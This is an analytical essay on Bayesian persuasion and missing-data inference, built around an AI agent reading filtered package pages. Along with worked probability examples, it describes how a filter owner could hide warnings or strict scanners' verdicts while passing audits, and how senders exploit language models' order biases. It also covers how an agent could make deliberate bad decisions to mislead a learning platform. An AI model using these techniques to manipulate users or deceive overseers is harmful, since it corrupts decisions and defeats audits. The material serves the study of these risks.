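Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, show that with more than two states, under a common condition, the best rule for an owner who wants installations reveals the bad news and hides detail about the good news. It reveals every state below a cutoff exactly and pools all the states above it, so the agent learns only that the state is above the cutoff. They call this upper censorship.

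Suppose a package's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent installs it if the expected quality is at least 0.6. Without any information, the agent expects 0.5 and declines. If the filter reveals everything, the agent installs the best 40% of packages. Hiding the bad news can't raise that share, because the hidden packages average less than 0.6. But if the filter reveals the quality of only the worst fifth, the agent can infer from silence that a package is not among them. The remaining packages average exactly 0.6, so the agent installs all of them, or 80% of the total.

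The owner has to hide how good the best packages are. The agent would install a package of quality 0.95 anyway, so if it can see that quality, the excess over what it requires doesn't help the owner. Pooling that package with mediocre ones raises the average quality the agent expects from the group.

The owner gets payoff $V(m)$ when the agent expects quality $m$. In general, upper censorship is best for every prior if and only if $V$ is S-shaped, meaning convex up to some point and concave beyond it ($V$ may also be convex or concave throughout). This shape arises naturally when the owner serves many users who demand different levels of quality. $V(m)$ is then the share of users who demand no more than $m$, and it is S-shaped exactly when the distribution of demands has a single peak.

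If the best cutoff $c$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and $m_c$ is the average quality above it, the cutoff satisfies

$$V(c) = V(m_c) + V'(m_c)\,(c - m_c).$$

On a graph of $V$, the tangent at the pool's average must meet the curve again at the cutoff. When the cutoff rises slightly, the packages that drop out of the pool lose users, and the packages that stay gain some because the pool's average rises. The equation holds where these two effects balance for the owner.

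For example, let the users' demands peak at 0.5 and thin out evenly towards 0 and 1, and let quality be uniform as before. Full disclosure and no disclosure each lead to installation in 50% of cases. The equation gives a cutoff of 0.23, which raises installations to 55%. A filter that instead hid the worst 77% and revealed the rest would lower them to 45%.

Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that decides in advance which media outlets to ban. Each outlet endorses the government if its performance exceeds the outlet's own standard and criticises it otherwise. When the condition holds, the government bans the outlets with high standards and permits the lenient ones, even though criticism from a lenient outlet is the most damaging. A filter that decides which security scanners' verdicts an agent sees could likewise drop the strict scanners, which fail many decent packages,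 and keep the lenient ones, which rarely fail a package but should be taken very seriously when they do. An auditor who checked only whether damning reports reached the agent would find nothing wrong.

The more willing the agent is to install, the less it learns. If the agent in the first example required only 0.55, the filter would reveal the worst tenth instead of the worst fifth. In the basic model, an owner who cares less about the user's welfare also reveals less. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that this doesn't hold in general, because bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can also reduce what the sender reveals.

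### An owner who is unsure of the agent's prior

The best rule leaves the agent only just willing to install, so a small error about its prior can stop it from installing anything. If the prior is 0.29 instead of 0.3, the agent's belief after a page with no warning is 0.49 under the three-in-seven rule, and it installs nothing. If the owner removes only 40% of the warnings, the agent still installs 58% of packages, for any prior down to 0.286.

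Dütting and colleagues prove in general that the sender's payoff jumps at certain priors under most fixed rules, but changes smoothly if the sender chooses the best rule for each prior. Their example of a jump is a courtroom, but the same jump can occur with a filter. If a filter removes half of the warnings and 33% of packages are safe, the agent's belief that a package is safe after an unwarned page is 0.496, and it declines everything. If wording on the page raises the agent's prior from 0.33 to one third, that belief rises to 0.5 and the agent installs about 66% of packages.

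Such wording is framing, and the limit on average beliefs does not constrain it, because that limit holds only for a given prior. A filter that only deletes text can do some framing through what it leaves in, but a summariser can do more because it chooses every word.

To test whether language models can find effective framings, Dütting and colleagues invented a clothing brand that sells to fashion-conscious buyers. A model wrote slogans and product descriptions, GPT-5.2 estimated what a buyer would believe about the products after reading them, and an ordinary solver computed the best discount scheme for that belief. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, as the writer, improved on the original text, which came from a real brand, and Claude improved on it more. To check GPT-5.2's estimates, the researchers had 55 people read the original text and then compare possible descriptions of the products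 in pairs. The beliefs inferred from their answers were very close to the estimates. But the check covered only that text, and no human read the improved texts as a buyer, so the gains have been shown only with a simulated buyer.

An owner who doesn't know the agent's prior can try to learn it from the agent's past decisions. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) considers a platform that sells access to language models and chooses what information a business customer gets. A customer who expects the platform to learn from its decisions may act against its own interest for a while, so that the platform learns the wrong prior and later designs the information in the customer's favour. An agent that many people use through the same filter could mislead the filter's owner in the same way, though it would have to make some bad decisions first.

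### Language models as senders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far one language model can shift another's support for a claim. They took 475 contested claims from four collections of human arguments. A receiver model rated its support for a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), read a message from a sender model, and rated the claim again. In a longer version, the exchange lasted three rounds. The table gives the average rise in the rating.

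| Sender | Receiver | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Stronger senders did better, but in a single round the receiver mattered more than the sender. An untrained sender with 3 billion parameters moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the small sender for each success against Llama raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 against Llama, and from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral, which was not used in training.

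Cheng and You base their design on Bayesian persuasion, but the theory probably rules out much of the gain they found. The receivers saw arguments but weren't told a rule for choosing them. If a receiver has well-calibrated priors, updates correctly and reports the rating nearest to its expected one, its average belief can't move, so any gain must come from rounding. Rounding the ratings before and after can add at most half a point each, or 1 point in total. Five of the average gains in the table are above 1 point, so either those receivers started out with too low an opinion of the claims or they gave the arguments too much weight. The second seems more likely for Mistral, which moved this far after one message from almost any sender.

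A closer test requires telling the receiver the rule. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) has language models play, among other games, a professor who writes recommendation letters and an employer who reads them. One student in three is strong, and the professor wants all of them hired, strong or weak. If the employer hires whenever a student is at least as likely to be strong as weak, the professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of the students hired. According to *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the method in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* writes the professor's rule directly into the employer's prompt, whereas in its own method the sender explains the rule in conversation. The first method corresponds to a filter whose rule the agent's developer has documented. In the second, the agent has to trust the owner's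 description of the rule.

Some models can work out such games. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models against published theory in 62 persuasion settings, and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the theory to pass. Both date from the first half of 2025, so current models can presumably do at least as well. An owner could then ask one to find a profitable filter rule.

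### Language models as receivers

Whether the theory's limit protects a real agent depends on how closely the agent follows Bayes' rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, evidence from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The models played the court, receiving the evidence in three instalments and deciding after each whether to convict. The most incriminating evidence came first in one condition and last in the other.

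The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with those that Bayes' rule implies from the same evidence, and the small models' beliefs less so. But the order of the evidence influenced all six models, even when the prompt told them to use Bayes' rule. After the first instalment, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases with incriminating openings and in 22% of the others. A perfect reasoner's verdicts would also have differed at that point, because the evidence read so far was different. GPT-5 violated Bayes' rule because the difference persisted after it had read the rest of the evidence. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to discount later, weaker evidence that conflicts with an early commitment.

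Senders can learn to exploit such habits. When Cheng and colleagues trained small models as prosecutors against a mixture of Bayesian and biased reasoners, the prosecutors shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained against Bayesian reasoners only, and the advantage held up against GPT-5-mini. The biases also let a filter influence beliefs without removing anything. If a filter keeps every sentence and always moves the warnings to the end, an informed Bayesian agent draws the same conclusions as before, but these models might not.

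## What does a gap in the input tell an agent?

If the agent opens a package's page and finds "[removed]" in place of a sentence, it can't recover the sentence, but the removal itself may be evidence about the package. The strength and direction of that evidence depend on what caused the gap. If a filter applied a fixed rule, the agent needs to know how often that rule leaves a gap on safe and on unsafe pages. If somebody with a stake in the decision chose what to hide, the agent also has to work out what that person would want to hide.

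### When the agent can ignore the removal

Statisticians met this problem in surveys and medical trials, where people skip questions or drop out. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given the visible values, this pattern of gaps is equally probable whatever the missing values are. The name is misleading, because the gaps may depend heavily on what is visible. A filter that cuts the comments from every page with a red banner meets the condition if it leaves the banner in place and the content of the comments doesn't affect whether they are cut.

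Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, extended the condition to data that are blurred rather than missing, such as rounded or grouped numbers. They called the extended condition coarsening at random. For a filter, let $C(y)$ be the set of original pages that remain possible once the agent has read the filtered text $y$. The removal is ignorable if $f(y \mid x)$, the probability that the filter turns page $x$ into $y$, is the same for every page in $C(y)$. That probability then appears in every term of the informed agent's formula and cancels:

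$$P(\omega \mid y) = \frac{P(\omega)\sum_{x \in C(y)} P(x \mid \omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} P(\omega')\sum_{x \in C(y)} P(x \mid \omega')}$$

The agent still has to recognise that something is missing, because $C(y)$ contains every way of filling the gap. But it no longer needs to know how often the filter makes such gaps.

Silently removing half the warnings fails this test because the two probabilities differ. A page that never had a warning always arrives without one, while a page that had a warning arrives without it only half the time.

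Whether a removal is ignorable also depends on the question the agent is trying to answer. If a redactor masks every personal name, a mask is conclusive evidence that a name was there but no evidence about which name it was. If the redactor caught common names more often than rare ones, a mask would also make a common name more likely.

When an agent is learning about something general, such as the share of unsafe packages in a registry, Rubin also requires that the filter's settings not depend on that share. The cleaner that deletes any sentence found on more than half of the pages violates this requirement. If all warnings use the same stock sentence and an agent reads thousands of cleaned pages without seeing it, either no package is unsafe or more than half are.

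Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that statisticians had been using the term for two different conditions. Rubin's original condition has to hold only for the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The original is enough for an agent that applies Bayes' rule to the page in front of it, but assessing how a method performs over many samples requires the stricter version.

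### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall puzzle shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2.

It is tempting to reason that the car isn't behind door 3, so doors 1 and 2 are equally likely. That is the formula above, with the host as the filter. But if the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let $q$ be the probability that he then opens door 3. The correct posterior is

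$$P(\text{car behind door 1} \mid \text{host opens door 3}) = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If the host tosses a coin, $q$ is ½ and the posterior is ⅓, so switching wins two times in three. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, $q$ is 0 and the car is certainly behind door 2. The shortcut gives ½, which is right only if $q$ is 1. In that case the host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so ½ is wrong whenever he opens door 2. Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that no rule the host could follow makes the shortcut correct for both doors.

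Suppose a different host has forgotten where the car is, tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. The contestant sees the same thing as before, but the probability that the car is behind door 1 is now ½, because this host was equally likely to open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2.

The difficulty is that the reports overlap. "Not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" both leave door 1 possible, so when the car is there, somebody has to choose between two true reports. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the shortcut is guaranteed to work only if the possible reports never overlap. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die, in which the reports are "1 to 4" and "3 to 6" and the speaker tosses a coin when both are true. After hearing "1 to 4", the probability of a three is ⅙, not the ¼ that the shortcut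 gives, because ones and twos always lead to that report and threes and fours do so only half the time. No rule for choosing between these two reports would make the shortcut correct for both.

A deterministic filter avoids the overlap because it maps each original page to exactly one output. The agent can then condition on the set of pages that produce the output it sees, but it has to know that set, which amounts to knowing the filter's rule.

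### A mark on the package page

Suppose half of the safe pages in the package example carry a harmless notice, such as one about a new logo, and a filter replaces every warning and every harmless notice with "[removed]".

Of every 100 pages, 70 are unsafe and marked, 15 are safe and marked, and 15 are safe and unmarked. An unmarked page is therefore certainly safe. For a marked one,

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.18$$

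The mark lowers the agent's belief that the page is safe from 0.30 to 0.18, although the agent does not know what the removed text contained. More generally, if the filter marks a share $a$ of the safe pages and a share $b$ of the unsafe ones, the posterior probability that a marked page is safe is $0.3a/(0.3a+0.7b)$.

| What the filter replaces with a mark | Pages marked | Belief in "safe" after a mark |
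|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 70% | 0 |
| Warnings and harmless notices | 85% | 0.18 |
| The notice area of randomly chosen pages | Any share | 0.30 |
| Harmless notices only | 15% | 1.00 |

When the marks fall at random, $a$ equals $b$ and the belief stays at 0.30.

If the filter removed the same text silently, the agent would decline everything and score 0.7. With marks, it installs the 15 unmarked packages and scores 0.85, recovering half of the score it lost to the filter. The marks help the user, but they can defeat the purpose of redaction. A mark that reads "[security warning removed]" reveals that the page had a warning, which is all that mattered about the warning. A filter owner who needs to hide which pages had warnings would have to mark every page or none.

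### Where ignorable gaps come from

A gap is guaranteed to be ignorable if whoever decides what to reveal can't see the hidden values. *Marformer* (2026) makes this point about systems that acquire data one item at a time. Such a system chooses what to look at next without access to the items still hidden, so its decision to stop can't depend on them. An agent that opens pages one by one and stops when it has seen enough creates gaps of this kind. Redactors, cleaners and sanitisers read the text before they delete it, so the gaps they leave may not be ignorable. Even cutting every page at 2,000 words reveals which pages were longer than that, and if warnings make pages longer, a cut makes it more likely that the page had a warning.

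Timing can also cause gaps that carry no information about the state. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) studies agents that see a changing state exactly, but only at random moments. A long gap between observations is not a sign that something is wrong, but it makes the last observation less useful. In the stable processes that the paper examines most closely, the best forecast moves back towards the long-run average as that observation ages. Two agents with old observations will therefore make similar forecasts, so their agreement doesn't show that either is up to date.

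Reading more of the page can make a gap less safe to ignore. Suppose that an agent starts with a belief of 0.30 that a package is safe. A third of site owners are cautious, regardless of whether their package is safe. Cautious owners, and only they, blank out the notice area with a mark, and they always post a banner, "use at your own risk". Other owners post the banner only if the package is unsafe. If the agent overlooks the banner, it can ignore the mark too, since 0.30 is correct for marked pages. If it takes the banner into account but still ignores the mark, its belief falls to 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. That is too low, because cautious owners post the banner whether or not the package is safe, so the correct belief for a marked page is still 0.30.

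Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, found this kind of problem in a Stockholm health survey. Their analysis of changes in sexual identity was biased towards zero when it used income to help fill the gaps, although income was fully recorded. Standard advice is to include every fully recorded variable, but they recommend including only those that causally affect the quantities of interest or whether those quantities are missing. They also ask analysts to justify their account of what caused the gaps instead of just assuming that the cause is harmless.

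A filter can also be harmless on average and misleading on every page it shortens. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) gives an example with three independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes. The reader sees all three facts, the first two, or only the first, each a third of the time. The filter shows just the first two with probability ½ if the third is yes and ⅙ if it is no, and just the first with those probabilities reversed. A missing third fact is therefore yes with probability ¾ when two facts are visible and ¼ when one is. An agent that ignores the filter and acts on a single page will put the probability at ½ in both cases, and be wrong each time. Across the whole collection these errors cancel, so an analyst who ignores the filter still gets the right overall picture.

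An agent often can't tell from the filtered pages alone whether a removal is ignorable. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, with finitely many possibilities, any distribution of filtered data is consistent with coarsening at random. In the marked example, the agent sees marks on 85% of pages and clean text on the rest. Random marks in a registry where every package is safe would explain this equally well. The agent can rule that out only because it knows from another source that 70% of packages are unsafe.

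### When somebody chooses what to hide

Now suppose the author chooses whether to leave a gap. Each package has an audit score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. The author knows the score and can publish the audit or withhold it, but can't forge it. The author wants the agent's estimate of the score to be as high as possible, and the agent knows this.

If no author published an audit, the agent would estimate a score of 50 for each package. Every author with a score above 50 would then do better by publishing. Once they do, the remaining packages average 25, so authors with scores between 25 and 50 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, and authors with scores above that publish. This continues until only the worst possible score stays hidden, so the agent should read a missing audit as a score of 0.

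Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981) developed the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Hotz and Xiao credit Paul Milgrom with reaching it independently in the same year. Unravelling can happen without a law that forces disclosure or a promise from the author, but only if the agent draws the inference, which people often fail to do.

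It also needs good news that an author can prove, such as a certificate. If the registry only puts warnings on unsafe packages, and authors can delete them without leaving a trace, the author of a safe package can't prove it is safe, because an unsafe package's page looks the same once its warning is deleted.

### Why some authors stay silent

The argument fails when publishing is costly or when the author may have nothing to publish. The table shows the result for the same audit scores, with costs measured in points.

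| Situation | Authors who stay silent | Agent's estimate from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Every author has an audit, and publishing is free | Only those with a score of 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs every author 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| One author in four has no audit | Those without one, and those below 33 | 33 |
| Publishing costs 0 or 50, with equal chances | Those below 35 if it is free, and below 85 if it costs 50 | 35 |

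If publishing has a known cost of 10 and silence is worth 10, an author who scores 20 does equally well either way. An author who scores lower does better by staying silent.

The third row follows Dye's 1985 model, in which the agent can't tell an author who is hiding something from one who has nothing to hide. If a share $q$ of authors have no audit, the others publish only scores above

$$t = \frac{100\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

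When $q$ is one in four, the cutoff is 33. Half of the silent packages are then unaudited, with an average score of 50, and half have hidden scores that average 17, so the overall average is 33. Because the cutoff depends on the square root of $q$, even a small chance that an author has no audit has a large effect. If only one author in a hundred has no audit, 9% of all authors can still hide a bad one.

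A filter can create this doubt even when every author has an audit. Suppose a cleaner silently drops one published audit in four. The calculation is the same, so authors with scores below 33 stop publishing, because the agent can't tell whether they withheld their audits or the cleaner dropped them. If the cleaner left a mark wherever it dropped an audit, the agent could tell, and unravelling would resume.

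The last row of the table illustrates a result from *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) that more bad news comes out when disclosure costs vary. In the model, outsiders don't know each firm's cost. A fixed cost is one special case, and Dye's model, in which the cost is either zero or infinite, is another. If publishing cost every author 25, nobody with a score below 50 would publish. If it instead costs 0 or 50, still averaging 25, authors who can publish for free reveal scores as low as 35, while an author with a score of 80 and a cost of 50 stays silent. So the agent can't assume that an author who publishes has a better score than one who stays silent, or that silence always means a poor score.

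Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts. Many of those forecasts contained bad news, which they argue the classical models would rule out. They also show that a disclosure cost doesn't always lead to withholding, contrary to a common belief. If disastrous values are frequent enough, the silent firms can look so bad on average that even a firm with poor results will pay to disclose them.

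### How much evidence was there?

An audit score is a single number, so if it is withheld, the agent knows what is missing. With test results, reviews or search hits, the agent may see plenty of evidence without knowing whether there was more. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) analyses a sender who has a large set of true observations and may drop any of them.

Suppose 30% of packages are safe. Safe packages pass 80% of their test runs, and unsafe ones pass 50%. Half of all authors have run 500 tests and half have run 800, regardless of safety. An unsafe package with 800 runs has 400 passes and 400 failures. If its author leaves out 300 of the failures, the record shows 400 passes and 100 failures, the same as the full record of a safe package with 500 runs. Safe packages with 500 runs make up 15% of all packages and unsafe packages with 800 runs make up 35%, so an agent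 that sees this record should put the probability that the package is safe at 0.15/0.50, or 0.30. This is the same probability it had before it read the 500 test results, even though all of them are true.

The honest author with 500 runs suffers most, getting no credit for publishing everything because others can produce the same record by trimming. A safe package with 800 runs can show 640 passes, which no unsafe package can match. Gao finds more generally that authors with a lot of unfavourable data gain at the expense of authors with a little favourable data. This effect shrinks as the agent becomes more certain about how much data existed, and the imitation would fail completely if the agent knew the exact number of runs.

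The sender here leaves in some bad results to hide the omissions, so an agent shouldn't take them as a sign that the record is complete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about a hedge fund that can cut off the early part of its trading record. Investors don't know when the fund started trading. If they took the record at face value, the manager would start it wherever the surplus of good weeks over bad ones is largest, but in equilibrium some managers start earlier and show extra losses. If all managers with poor records showed nothing, investors would judge an empty record so harshly that managers with only slightly poor records would do better to show them in full. A compacted context is similar because the oldest material is gone and the agent may not know how much of it there was, although a summariser usually has no incentive to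 make anyone look good.

Knowing the amount isn't always enough either. In Bird and Frug's *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (2026), an intermediary sees two results in every period and must pass on exactly one, unaltered. Let $s$ be the chance that a safe package passes a test and $u$ the chance that an unsafe one does. The intermediary can't avoid showing a pass when both results are passes, so a safe package shows passes at least $s^2$ of the time. An unsafe one can show a pass unless both results are failures, so it shows passes at most $1-(1-u)^2$ of the time. An intermediary that knows the state can keep the reader ignorant forever if

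$$s^2 \le 1-(1-u)^2$$

With $s$ at 0.8 and $u$ at 0.2, safe packages show at least 64% passes and unsafe ones at most 36%, so a reader who sees enough results will learn whether a package is safe, whatever the intermediary does. With $s$ at 0.6 and $u$ at 0.4, safe packages can show as few as 36% passes and unsafe ones as many as 64%. The intermediary can then show passes half the time for every package, so the reader learns nothing, however many true results they see.

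Bird and Frug prove that either the reader is sure to learn the truth in the long run, or the intermediary can produce practically any spread of long-run beliefs that averages to the prior. The intermediary doesn't have to know the state at the start. In a version of the 0.6 and 0.4 case with equal priors, it can pass on one result at random for seven periods. By then it has learned enough from the results it withheld to block the reader's further learning, and the reader never becomes 95% sure.

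### Topics the agent has never considered

All of these inferences work only if the agent can list what might be missing. The sum in its formula runs over possible original pages, and it can't include a page the agent has never conceived of. If it has never occurred to the agent that a package might send users' files to a server, a page that doesn't mention this will look complete to it.

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, report a theorem by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper that unravelling breaks down when a receiver is unaware of a dimension, because the receiver then infers nothing from the sender's silence about it. Being unaware of a topic differs from giving it a low probability, since an agent that only thinks file uploads unlikely can still become suspicious when a page avoids the subject.

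The sender then has to decide whether to bring the subject up. In Francetich and Schipper's model, a buyer hires a contractor without knowing the full range of what the job might cost. If the buyer is unaware only that costs can be very high, high-cost contractors will speak up, because otherwise the buyer's offers won't cover their costs. But if the buyer is unaware only of very low costs, no contractor mentions them, since doing so would make every contractor look expensive. Li, Peitz and Zhao consider a firm whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient, where some consumers don't know about the risk. The firm is more likely to advertise the facts if its product is good and if many consumers already know about the risk.

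When the agent learns of a new possibility, it has to shift some probability to it from the old ones. Francetich and Schipper use a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged unless the agent has reason to rule one out. Suppose the agent gave "safe" 30% and "contains malware" 70%. If it now gives "uploads files" 20%, "safe" falls to 24% and "contains malware" to 56%.

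A redaction mark can help if it names the subject of the removed text. "[Data collection policy removed]" alerts the agent to a topic it may have overlooked, whereas a plain "[removed]" only shows that it hasn't read something.

### What the agent needs to know

To interpret a gap, an agent needs to know the filter's rule, how much the filter removed and who decided what to remove. It doesn't always need exact figures. If a package page carries a mark, installing is right only if the filter marks safe pages at least 7/3 times as often as unsafe ones. An agent that is confident the ratio is lower can decline without knowing either rate. The contestant in the Monty Hall problem doesn't need exact figures either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) notes that switching gives the best guaranteed result whichever door the host opens. The chance of winning by staying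 is $q/(1+q)$, which is never above ½, where $q$ is the chance that the host would open the door he did if the contestant's first choice was right.

The amount missing matters most when the visible evidence looks complete. For the package with 400 passes and 100 failures, adding a line with the total number of tests the author ran would change the probability of safety from 0.30 to 0 if the total were 800, and to 1 if it were 500.

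Who left the audit out can matter just as much. If a cleaner deletes every audit, a missing one leaves the agent's estimate at 50. If the author withheld it and could have published it for free, the estimate should be 0. A mark from the cleaner lets the agent tell the two cases apart only if authors can't write the mark themselves. Otherwise an author with a bad score can type "[removed]" where the audit should be.

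## What goes wrong when an agent ignores the filter?

A naive agent takes the filtered text at face value. Anyone who knows the filter rule can predict the direction of the agent's errors, and often their size.

### The direction of the error

Suppose the agent is weighing two hypotheses, that a package is good and that it is bad. For each hypothesis $h$, let $N(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the naive agent gives to seeing the text $y$, and let $P(y \mid h)$ be the real probability that the filter delivers it. The ratio $k_h = P(y \mid h)/N(y \mid h)$ measures how much more common the text is than the naive agent supposes. If a naive and an informed agent start from the same prior, the prior cancels and

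$$\frac{\text{naive odds that the package is good}}{\text{correct odds that it is good}} = \frac{k_{\text{bad}}}{k_{\text{good}}}$$

If the filter makes a flattering text more common mainly for bad packages, the naive agent is too optimistic. If a news service reports every burglary and no quiet nights, a naive reader is too pessimistic about crime. Ignoring the filter does no harm if it changes a text's frequency by the same factor for good and bad packages, as when it picks at random what to show.

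A cleaner with no motive might delete 20% of the warnings in the package example because they look like stock text. Of every 100 packages, all 30 safe ones would then arrive without a warning, and so would 14 of the 70 unsafe ones. The correct probability that a package without a warning is safe is therefore 0.30/0.44, or about 0.68. The naive agent assigns it a probability of 1 and can't easily recover, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1.

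When the stakes are equal, the overconfidence does no harm, because a belief of 0.68 is also high enough to justify installing. But if installing a safe package gains 1, installing an unsafe one loses 9, and declining gains nothing, the agent should install only if its belief that the package is safe is at least 0.9. The naive agent installs all 44 unwarned packages, gaining 30 and losing 126, while an informed agent declines them and breaks even.

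A filter can also mislead by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose that 30% of packages are good, and that each review is favourable with probability 2/3 for a good package and 1/3 for a bad one. The filter shows three of each package's ten reviews, choosing favourable ones first and filling any remaining places with unfavourable ones.

Three favourable reviews drawn at random would be eight times as likely for a good package as for a bad one, because $(2/3)^3/(1/3)^3 = 8$. But this filter shows three favourable reviews whenever at least three of the ten are favourable. That happens for 99.7% of good packages and 70.1% of bad ones, so seeing three favourable reviews should multiply the odds that the package is good by only about 1.4.

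| Reviews shown | Naive shift in the odds | Correct shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable | 8 to 1 for good | 1.4 to 1 for good |
| Two favourable, one unfavourable | 2 to 1 for good | 64 to 1 for bad |
| One favourable, two unfavourable | 2 to 1 for bad | 256 to 1 for bad |
| Three unfavourable | 8 to 1 for bad | 1,024 to 1 for bad |

In the second row, the naive agent's belief moves in the wrong direction. This filter shows an unfavourable review only when no favourable ones are left, so the other seven must be unfavourable too, but the agent treats the one it sees as a minor flaw.

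After three favourable reviews, the naive agent's belief that the package is good rises from 0.30 to 0.77, and it installs the package. The correct belief is 0.38. Over many packages the naive agent scores 0.51, compared with 0.70 if it had skipped the reviews and 0.76 if the filter had shown three at random. Reading more filtered reviews increases the error. If a second site applies the same rule to ten fresh reviews and also shows three favourable ones, the naive agent multiplies its original odds that the package is good by 64, when the correct factor is 2.

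### Experiments on withheld numbers

Economists use the term "selection neglect" for the failure to correct for how the visible evidence was chosen. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people treat silence with enough suspicion. In each round, a computer gave one participant, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

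If everyone reasoned perfectly, the unravelling argument would apply, and receivers would take silence to mean a 1. In practice, senders reported nearly all the 4s and 5s, about four in five 3s, fewer than half of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. The best guess after silence was therefore somewhat above 1, but receivers still guessed too high. In the 2018 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues describe 324 participants playing 45 rounds each and give these averages for the rounds in which the sender said nothing.

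| Condition | Rounds 1–15: true number | Rounds 1–15: guess | Rounds 31–45: true number | Rounds 31–45: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.81 | 2.33 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.88 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 2.19 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

A receiver who drew no inference from silence would guess 3, the average of the numbers. So receivers were suspicious, but not enough, and senders profited from this. A sender who held a 2 and kept quiet could expect a guess slightly above 2.

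Telling receivers the true number after every round, even when the sender had withheld it, nearly eliminated the error by the end. When receivers without this feedback played one more round for ten times the money, their mistakes were about as large as before. After the 45 rounds, some participants saw how often everyone in their session had reported and withheld each number, which is close to being told the filter rule, but their guesses still didn't fall.

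Switching between the two roles didn't correct participants' own naivety about silence either. As senders, they predicted quite well how high receivers would guess, so they could exploit the receivers' naivety. But they thought senders reported a 2 only 28% of the time, when the true figure was 43%.

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth tried two more remedies in a similar game. One version let pairs of receivers discuss their guesses for up to a minute. The other described the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating and the sender as the restaurant's owner, in case the abstract setting had confused people. Neither change made the receivers noticeably more suspicious.

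### Averaging what is visible

In these games, the receiver has to work out what another person would want to hide, which is hard. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed that difficulty by having a computer select the information under a rule that every participant knew.

The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant had to estimate their average. The participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. After a guess of "above", the computer showed all the remaining numbers above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse. Participants had to pass a test on these rules before starting.

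In one task, a participant who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. The median answer was 120, halfway between that and 130, the average of the visible numbers. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 110. The control group had no more information, so the difference came from displaying the 70s.

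Enke's formula for the error splits it into parts. In words,

$$\text{error} = \chi \times \text{share hidden} \times (\text{visible average} - \text{expected hidden average})$$

where $\chi$ is the degree of neglect, 0 for a perfect reasoner and 1 for someone who simply averages the visible numbers. In the example a third of the numbers are hidden and the averages are 130 and 70, so full neglect gives an error of 20. A filter that hides a lot does little damage if the hidden material resembles the visible material, and a filter that hides only a little can do serious damage if the two are very different.

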